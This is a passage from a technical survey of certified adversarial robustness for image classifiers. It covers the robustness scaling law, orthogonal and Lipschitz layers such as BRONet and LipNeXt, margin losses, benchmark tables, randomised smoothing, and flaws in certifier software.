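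3. **A family with p parameters offers only a limited number of attempts.** A finite list of about exp(p × a logarithmic factor) functions approximates the whole family. One of them can be expected to match the noise only if this number outweighs the small probability in step 2, so p must be at least of order ndη²/L². Solving for L gives the law.

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. For a network with p = 1.54 million parameters, √(nd/p) is 10. Reducing it to 1 takes 100 times as many parameters, or one for each number in the training images. The smooth score that Huster and colleagues built from distances to the training images requires the same storage because it keeps every image.

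These numbers show how the bound scales but don't give a usable limit for real networks. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves a version with explicit constants but does not try to optimise them. With c = 1 and 1.54 million parameters, its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is below 0.01. The units also matter, because inputs in the standard examples have a total standard deviation of about 1, compared with about 14 for CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1. A Lipschitz constant of 10 on the law's scale is therefore about 0.7 in pixel units, and a score of 1 would still have a certified radius of 1.4, almost three times the usual ℓ2 budget.

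The assumption of noise is also essential. Without it, a smooth function may fit the labels perfectly however many examples there are. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is mislabelled. If labels are −1 or 1 and 3.3% of them are flipped at random, σ² is about 0.13. Since η can't exceed σ², this reduces the bound by at least a factor of 7.

Real images may not be isoperimetric either. For arbitrary distributions on a bounded space, Wu and colleagues proved only a lower bound of order √(n/p), without the factor d. For the same CIFAR-10 network, the square root falls from 10 to 0.18. They conclude that on the order of n parameters may be enough for a smooth network, although a weaker lower bound doesn't prove that one exists. They also proved a lower bound of order n^(1/d) for networks of any size. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is only 1.004, and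 increasing it to 10 would take 10³⁰⁷² images.

Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee a smooth fit. Peter cites Bombari and colleagues (2023), who analyzed two simplified kinds of network. The first kind keeps its earlier weights random and trains only the last layer, and it was not robust at any size. The second, a linear approximation to a trained network, met the law's bound once p was of order nd.

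Later proofs have extended the law. According to Peter, Shmalo proved it in July 2026 for two-layer networks with arbitrarily large weights and normally distributed inputs, up to one logarithmic factor. Peter's extensions cover less tightly concentrated inputs, mixtures of unequal components, and examples that depend on one another in sequence. For networks with K outputs, his general bound on the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is weaker by a factor of √K, unless the noise doesn't depend on the input.

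All these versions concern squared error, but a classifier's predictions are either right or wrong. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) replaces the Lipschitz constant with a measure of how stable the predicted label is. As Peter summarises the result, a classifier that fits n examples has an average distance to its decision boundary of at most order p/(n√d), where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the family and is at least n. This logarithm is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Keeping that distance from shrinking as d grows therefore requires p of order n√d, which is about 2.8 million for CIFAR-10, compared with 154 million for nd.

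### How much data robustness takes

Even a network with enough parameters has to learn a rule that works on new images. Prach and Lampert constructed a problem where learning such a rule is easy for an ordinary classifier and practically impossible for a robust one. Each input has d − 1 coordinates that are randomly −1 or 1, and an arbitrary table assigns a label to every combination of them. The last coordinate is a tiny number with the same sign as the label. An ordinary classifier can classify every input correctly by reading the sign of that coordinate. A robust classifier can't rely on that coordinate, because a tiny perturbation can set it to zero, so the classifier has to learn the table.

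With 50,000 training examples, 23 coordinates are enough to make the table unlearnable. The table has 2²² entries, about 4.2 million, and the examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Any learning method can only guess the rest, so its robust accuracy averages less than 51% over all possible tables. Yet every table has a perfectly robust classifier, because distinct combinations are at least 2 apart.

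CIFAR-10 has a milder form of the same problem. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The 2,560 components after the first 512 contain about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on these components alone reached 85% accuracy on test images, but a 1-Lipschitz network reached 9% certified robust accuracy, no better than guessing. The first 16 components contain 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them reached 43% test accuracy. Much of the information that generalises easily therefore lies in variations too small for a robust classifier to rely on.

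They then trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with proportionally more epochs on smaller subsets to keep computation constant. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255. More computation on the same images helped much less. A convolutional network and a fully connected one did about equally well after long training, although convolutions usually help a great deal with images.

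The full training set gave about 62%. If the trend continued, 90% would take five to six more doublings, or about 2.4 million images. The true number is probably higher, because gains must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, and they already did on MNIST. Prach and Lampert also trained on up to a million images generated by a diffusion model. Certified accuracy kept rising at first, but the gains faded when the network stayed the same size. The lower quality of the generated images may also have contributed.

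Capacity did not limit these networks on the original data. A fully connected 1-Lipschitz network trained for 3,000 epochs without the usual random crops and flips had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. On MNIST, by contrast, Huster and colleagues had found certificates about equally weak on training and test images. Their networks used ReLU, while Prach and Lampert's used MaxMin, which may explain part of the difference.

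This overfitting also bears on a claim by Béthune and colleagues that a 1-Lipschitz network can be arbitrarily large without risking overfitting, provided the margin is suitable. They support the claim with a bound on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which a family of classifiers can assign every combination of labels. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the network, but it grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image and a margin of 1, their formula gives a lower bound on the VC dimension with more than 3,400 digits, and a guarantee based on the VC dimension would need at least that many training images.

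CIFAR-10 images consist of 3,072 numbers, but they vary in far fewer independent ways. Prach and Lampert estimated their effective dimension at about 28, based on how quickly the distance to the nearest training image shrinks as the dataset grows. Even with so few dimensions, they calculated that a typical test image would have a training image within an ℓ2 distance of about 1 only if the training set contained at least 10³¹ images. Simply comparing new images with stored ones is therefore not a practical way to build a robust classifier.

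## Exact constraints and certified accuracy after Parseval networks

Parseval training pulls each weight matrix towards orthonormal rows while the gradient of the loss pulls it away, so the trained network has no guaranteed limit on its slope. With a guaranteed limit, a single pass through the network gives the margin and therefore a certified radius. Later researchers made the constraint exact mainly by computing the weights with a formula that can only produce matrices of norm 1 or less, or by changing the optimiser so that its steps never leave the set of orthogonal matrices.

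### Orthogonal matrices by formula

Suppose training adjusts a square matrix θ without any constraint, and the network multiplies its input by a matrix W computed from θ. Two popular formulas for W start from A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is −A. In two dimensions, A always has rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), with one free number a. The Cayley transform then gives

W = (I + A)(I − A)⁻¹.

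For a = 0.5, I + A has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1), and the inverse of I − A has rows (0.8, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.8). Their product W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Each row has length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the rows are perpendicular, because 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The same holds in any dimension. The transpose of W is (I + A)⁻¹(I − A), and since I + A and I − A commute, the factors in WᵀW cancel, leaving the identity.

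The other formula is the matrix exponential,

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

In two dimensions, A² = −a²I, so the series adds up to the matrix with rows (cos a, −sin a) and (sin a, cos a), a rotation by the angle a. The Cayley transform also gives a rotation, but its angle never reaches 180° because, as Luo and colleagues note, the transform can't produce an orthogonal matrix with −1 as an eigenvalue.

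W is orthogonal for every value of θ, so it stays orthogonal throughout training without a β to balance against the loss. But each training step has to evaluate the formula and its derivative for every layer. After training, one can usually compute W once and store it.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, built BRONet, a network that uses reflections instead of rotations. Their formula is W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, where V can be any matrix with independent columns. W reverses every direction in the span of V's columns and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). V can have far fewer columns than W, which saves time and memory. One such layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix, but two reflections in a row can make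 a rotation.

A layer can also have an exact bound without being orthogonal. Prach and Lampert used almost-orthogonal layers (AOL), which divide each column of θ by the square root of the corresponding row sum of |θᵀθ|. For the earlier example with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), θᵀθ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), so the divisor is √9 = 3. This reduces the spectral norm from 3 to exactly 1, but the rescaled layer shrinks the vector (1, −1) to a third of its length.

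### Convolutions

Orthonormal rows in the reshaped kernel don't make a convolution orthogonal, which is why Parseval networks had to divide by 3. One solution is to use the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution with wrap-around edges into a separate matrix at each frequency, and constrain those matrices. The convolution preserves length if all of them do. BRONet applies its reflection formula at each frequency, as Trockman and Kolter did with the Cayley transform in 2021. The equivalent ordinary kernel would be as large as the image, so these networks multiply in frequency space, and every layer needs a Fourier transform, complex arithmetic and an inverse transform.

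Other methods work on the kernel directly. Li and colleagues composed 2k − 1 small orthogonal operations into one k × k kernel, which then runs as an ordinary convolution. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) use the exponential series, applying the same convolution several times and adding up the results. The network has to cut the series short, so the sum isn't quite orthogonal. In the two-dimensional example with a = 1, stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix that stretches every vector by a factor of √1.25, about 1.12.

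More terms reduce this error, but Lai and colleagues warn that SOC layers can still have a Lipschitz constant above 1. They also saw LOT, which approximates a matrix square root step by step, lose its orthogonality with a common random initialisation, so approximate computation can break a constraint that is exact in theory.

### LipNeXt: an optimiser that only rotates

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, enforced the constraint in the optimiser. Their weight matrices start orthogonal, and each training step multiplies them by another orthogonal matrix, so they stay orthogonal. Suppose a weight matrix W is a two-dimensional rotation by 30°. An ordinary gradient step changes its four entries separately, and the result is usually not a rotation. LipNeXt's optimiser keeps only the part of the gradient that rotates W, so a step might change the angle from 30° to 30.5°.

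The multiplier is the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix A, so a truncated series works much better here than in SOC. If the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, the optimiser stops the series after the A²/2 term, and the multiplier stretches no vector by more than about two parts in ten million. The optimiser uses more terms for larger steps. To keep errors from building up, it replaces each matrix it updates with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch.

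Brau and colleagues know of no comparable update for convolution kernels. LipNeXt has no convolutions and instead mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels one pixel up, down, left or right, with wrap-around at the edges. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length exactly.

Hu and colleagues justify this choice with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around preserves the length of every image only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. The theorem is too broad as stated, because the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves the length of every signal of three numbers.

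The theorem does hold for kernels no more than half as wide as the image, which includes the small kernels that image networks normally use. To preserve length, a kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If a kernel this small has two or more non-zero entries, some shift makes exactly one pair of them overlap. The product of that pair isn't zero, so the kernel isn't perpendicular to that shifted copy.

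A LipNeXt block multiplies the channels at each pixel by an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them and reverses the multiplication. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the resulting numbers. The absolute value preserves the gradient's length, as sorting does. When Hu and colleagues removed the shifts from a CIFAR-10 network, its clean accuracy fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting all the channels lowered it to 79.0%, perhaps because the network then lost information about position in the image.

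### Losses that widen the margin

A known Lipschitz constant is of little use if the margins are tiny. In a 1-Lipschitz network, an image reaches the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255 if its margin exceeds √2 × 36/255, or about 0.20. The hinge loss aims at this threshold directly:

hinge loss = max(0, √2 Lε − m).

With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, a margin of 0.05 gives a loss of 0.15, and any margin above 0.20 gives zero.

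GloRo, the training method of Leino and colleagues, adds an abstention class whose score is the best rival's score plus √2 Lε, then trains with the ordinary log-loss on all the classes. Suppose the correct class scores 1.00 and the best rival 0.75, with L = 1. At ε = 36/255, the abstention score is 0.95, so the correct class still scores highest and the label is certified. At ε = 72/255, the abstention score is 1.15 and the network abstains. GloRo estimates L from the layers' spectral norms during training instead of fixing it at 1, so training can lower the loss either by widening the margins or by reducing L. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with a later variant, EMMA, which adjusts the required lead for each rival class.

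Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network can't widen every margin at once, so training shouldn't spend effort on images whose margins are already wide. Their logit-annealing loss is

−T (1 − p)^β ln p,

where p is the probability of the correct class after subtracting a fixed offset ξ from its score and dividing all the scores by a temperature T. The offset means that a bare win isn't enough, and the factor (1 − p)^β reduces the loss for images that win easily. (This β is unrelated to the one in Parseval training.) With β = 2, for example, the factor is 1/4 at p = 0.5 but 1/400 at p = 0.95.

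On CIFAR-100, this loss raised the median certified radius from 0.258 under the log-loss to 0.284. An alternative that rewards every increase in margin equally reached 0.275, with more variation between images. Certified accuracy changed only slightly. For the larger BRONet on CIFAR-10, it rose from 70.2% to 70.6% at a radius of 36/255 and fell from 43.0% to 42.5% at 108/255.

### Certified accuracy

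The table gives clean accuracy and certified robust accuracy, in percent, at three ℓ2 radii. The BRONet figures come from Lai and colleagues, and the LipNeXt figures from Hu and colleagues. Both papers list the Cayley and AOL results. "Generated" means the training set also included images from a diffusion model.

| Data and network | Parameters | Generated | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
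| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | |
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | | |
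| BRONet | 68 million | no | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | | |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

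On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 20 percentage points in five years, and much of the gain came from data. Adding four million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy from 70.6% to 78.3% without changing the network's size. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt further raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy. Both results fit Prach and Lampert's finding that the amount of training data limits certified accuracy more than network capacity does.

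The type of layer seems to matter less. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of Lipschitz layer into the same architecture, with the same loss and generated data. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for BRONet's reflections. This gap may overstate the difference between the layers, because memory limits allowed only two LOT layers in the main part of the network, compared with twelve of BRONet's.

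With generated data, doubling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.5 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2.5 points, but added less than one point at each of the larger radii. Among the networks trained without generated data, AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 but the lowest clean accuracy.

On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt leads BRONet by only half a point in certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. It has 23 times as many parameters but was trained without generated images. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network of the same size for a radius of 1. It reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for the same group's earlier LiResNet. LiResNet had only 51 million parameters, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of design from that of size.

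The design does make models of such sizes practical to train. On comparable hardware, an epoch on ImageNet took 17.8 minutes for the largest LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet. In a test with 400 of the ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Going from 32 to 128 layers at a width of 2,048 raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

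### Why the adversarial-training record isn't comparable

Adversarial training had reached about 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by 2024, at 8/255 in ℓ∞, and Bunzel's 2026 survey lists a model with 75.28%. This task is much harder than the one on which LipNeXt reaches 81.7%, because the ℓ∞ budget allows perturbations about twelve times as long, measured in ℓ2, as LipNeXt's radius of 36/255. If every number in the image changes by the same amount, that radius guarantees the label only for changes below 0.65 of a brightness step, while the ℓ∞ budget allows changes of eight steps.

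Also, 81.7% is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while 75.28% is an upper bound. A fair comparison would require attacking both networks in the same norm and at the same budget, and reporting certificates for both where they exist.

The amount of training differs too. According to Brau and colleagues, the 74% model trained on 300 million generated images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers fitted a scaling law that levels off at about 90%, and approaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations. Neither approach can therefore easily reach near-perfect robustness on CIFAR-10 through more computation alone.

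### Smoothing with noise

Randomised smoothing gives a classifier a bounded slope without constraining the network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image and uses an ordinary network to label the noisy copy. Let p_k be the probability that the network assigns the label k. The smoothed classifier chooses the class with the highest p_k.

To see why this is smooth, suppose the network's decision boundary is flat and an image lies at distance t from it, on the "cat" side. The noise carries the image across only if its component towards the boundary exceeds t. The probability p of "cat" is therefore Φ(t/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. So Φ⁻¹(p) = t/σ, which has slope 1/σ in t. Brau and colleagues restate the general lemma that Φ⁻¹(p_k) is 1/σ-Lipschitz for any network, however steep.

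If A is the most probable class and B the runner-up, the gap between Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B) can shrink at a rate of at most 2/σ. This gives

certified radius = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.32. More noise would increase the radius at fixed probabilities, but it also hides the object, which changes the probabilities. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 14, more than forty times the certified radius in this example.

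Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it by labelling many noisy copies of the image. Hu and colleagues say this takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image, and note that most published tests therefore cover at most 1,000 images. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, one can conclude only that p_A is above 0.9993, with a 0.1% risk of error, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises only to 3.8σ.

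The certificate is also probabilistic, and its statistics are easy to get wrong. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, found that some earlier procedures split the permitted risk between only two classes, which wrongly assumes that the top two are known in advance. Splitting it among all classes is valid but overly conservative for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they pool the unlikely classes and split the risk among a few groups. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tracks the noise through a linear approximation of the network to reduce computation, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast.

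Smoothing remains competitive despite its drawbacks because it works with any architecture. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches to certified ℓ2 robustness. Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% risk of a false certificate too high for security-critical uses. But deterministic certificates have also failed, in one case on a much larger scale.

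### When certificates are wrong

A certificate is valid only if the value used for L is at least as large as the true constant. GloRo estimates spectral norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by WᵀW and approaches the true norm from below. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), starting from (1, 0), the estimates are 2.24, 2.98 and 2.9998, while the true norm is 3. Starting from (1, −1), the estimate stays at 1. Small errors multiply across layers, so if the estimate is 1% too low in each of 32 layers, the certified radii are about 38% too large.

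Gram iteration avoids this by working on the matrix instead of a vector. It repeatedly replaces M with MᵀM, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries and converts the result back to the original scale. For the same matrix, its successive estimates are 3.16, 3.009 and 3.00006, all above the true norm.

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) trained an MNIST network with no defence, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next. This left the network's predictions and its true Lipschitz constant unchanged. But the GloRo software had a bug in its handling of small weights, so it computed a constant that was far too small and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% on the test images at a radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius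 for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

They found two more flaws in the same software. It certified any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius, and rounding could make it compute a Lipschitz constant of zero for networks with very small weights. All three flaws require unusual weights or inputs, but an attacker could supply them, for instance by publishing a network with a false claim of robustness.

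Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier that uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and proved its code correct with a program verifier. On an MNIST network trained with GloRo, it certified 95.74% of the images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original software. So the published accuracies of honestly trained networks are probably close to correct.

The proof left one gap, because it assumes that the network itself computes with exact numbers. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) points out that a network with rounded arithmetic isn't Lipschitz, since rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. For three normally trained networks, he found false certificates only at radii below about 0.000002, and none for real test images at the usual radii.

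An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but with rounding, 24 of the network's 9,549 certificates were demonstrably false. Its accuracy was still 98.33%. In a similar CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false. Murray's certifier adds an upper bound on the rounding error to the required margin and still takes only milliseconds per image.

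Rounding is also a concern for LipNeXt, one of the largest networks, which trains in bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits. Brau and colleagues warn that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic throughout training, not just in the final certification step.

### Transformers and the later life of the Parseval penalty

Exact constraints have so far been of little use for transformers, because standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. Brau and colleagues describe several replacements for self-attention. One scores each pair of vectors by their negative squared distance instead of their inner product, but the resulting bound gets worse as the number of vectors grows. Another, LipsFormer, uses a scaled cosine similarity and replaces the normalisation layers and residual connections. Brau and colleagues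 know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider these designs more useful for stabilising training. LipNeXt avoids attention. Its overall layout comes from LiResNet, a convolutional network, and the simple mixing steps of recent transformer-like designs inspired its shifts.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) looks for constraints that don't hurt ordinary accuracy. It compares seven ways of limiting weight norms on a small fully connected CIFAR-10 network trained with the Muon optimiser. Only three came within 1% of the validation accuracy reached with weight decay. One divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, and the other two cap its singular values, one sharply and one gradually. The transformer experiments use these three methods. All three set an upper limit and let singular values fall below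 it, unlike the Parseval penalty, which pushes every singular value towards the same number.

That property has given the Parseval penalty a second use. *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning* adds the term

λ ‖WWᵀ − sI‖²

to the training loss for every layer except the last, both in the network that chooses actions and in the one that estimates their value. The factor s sets the target, so with s = 4 the penalty pulls all singular values towards 2. Such a layer doubles distances, which would weaken a robustness certificate but doesn't matter here. The aim is to keep the network trainable when its task changes, and for that the singular values need to be equal, not small.
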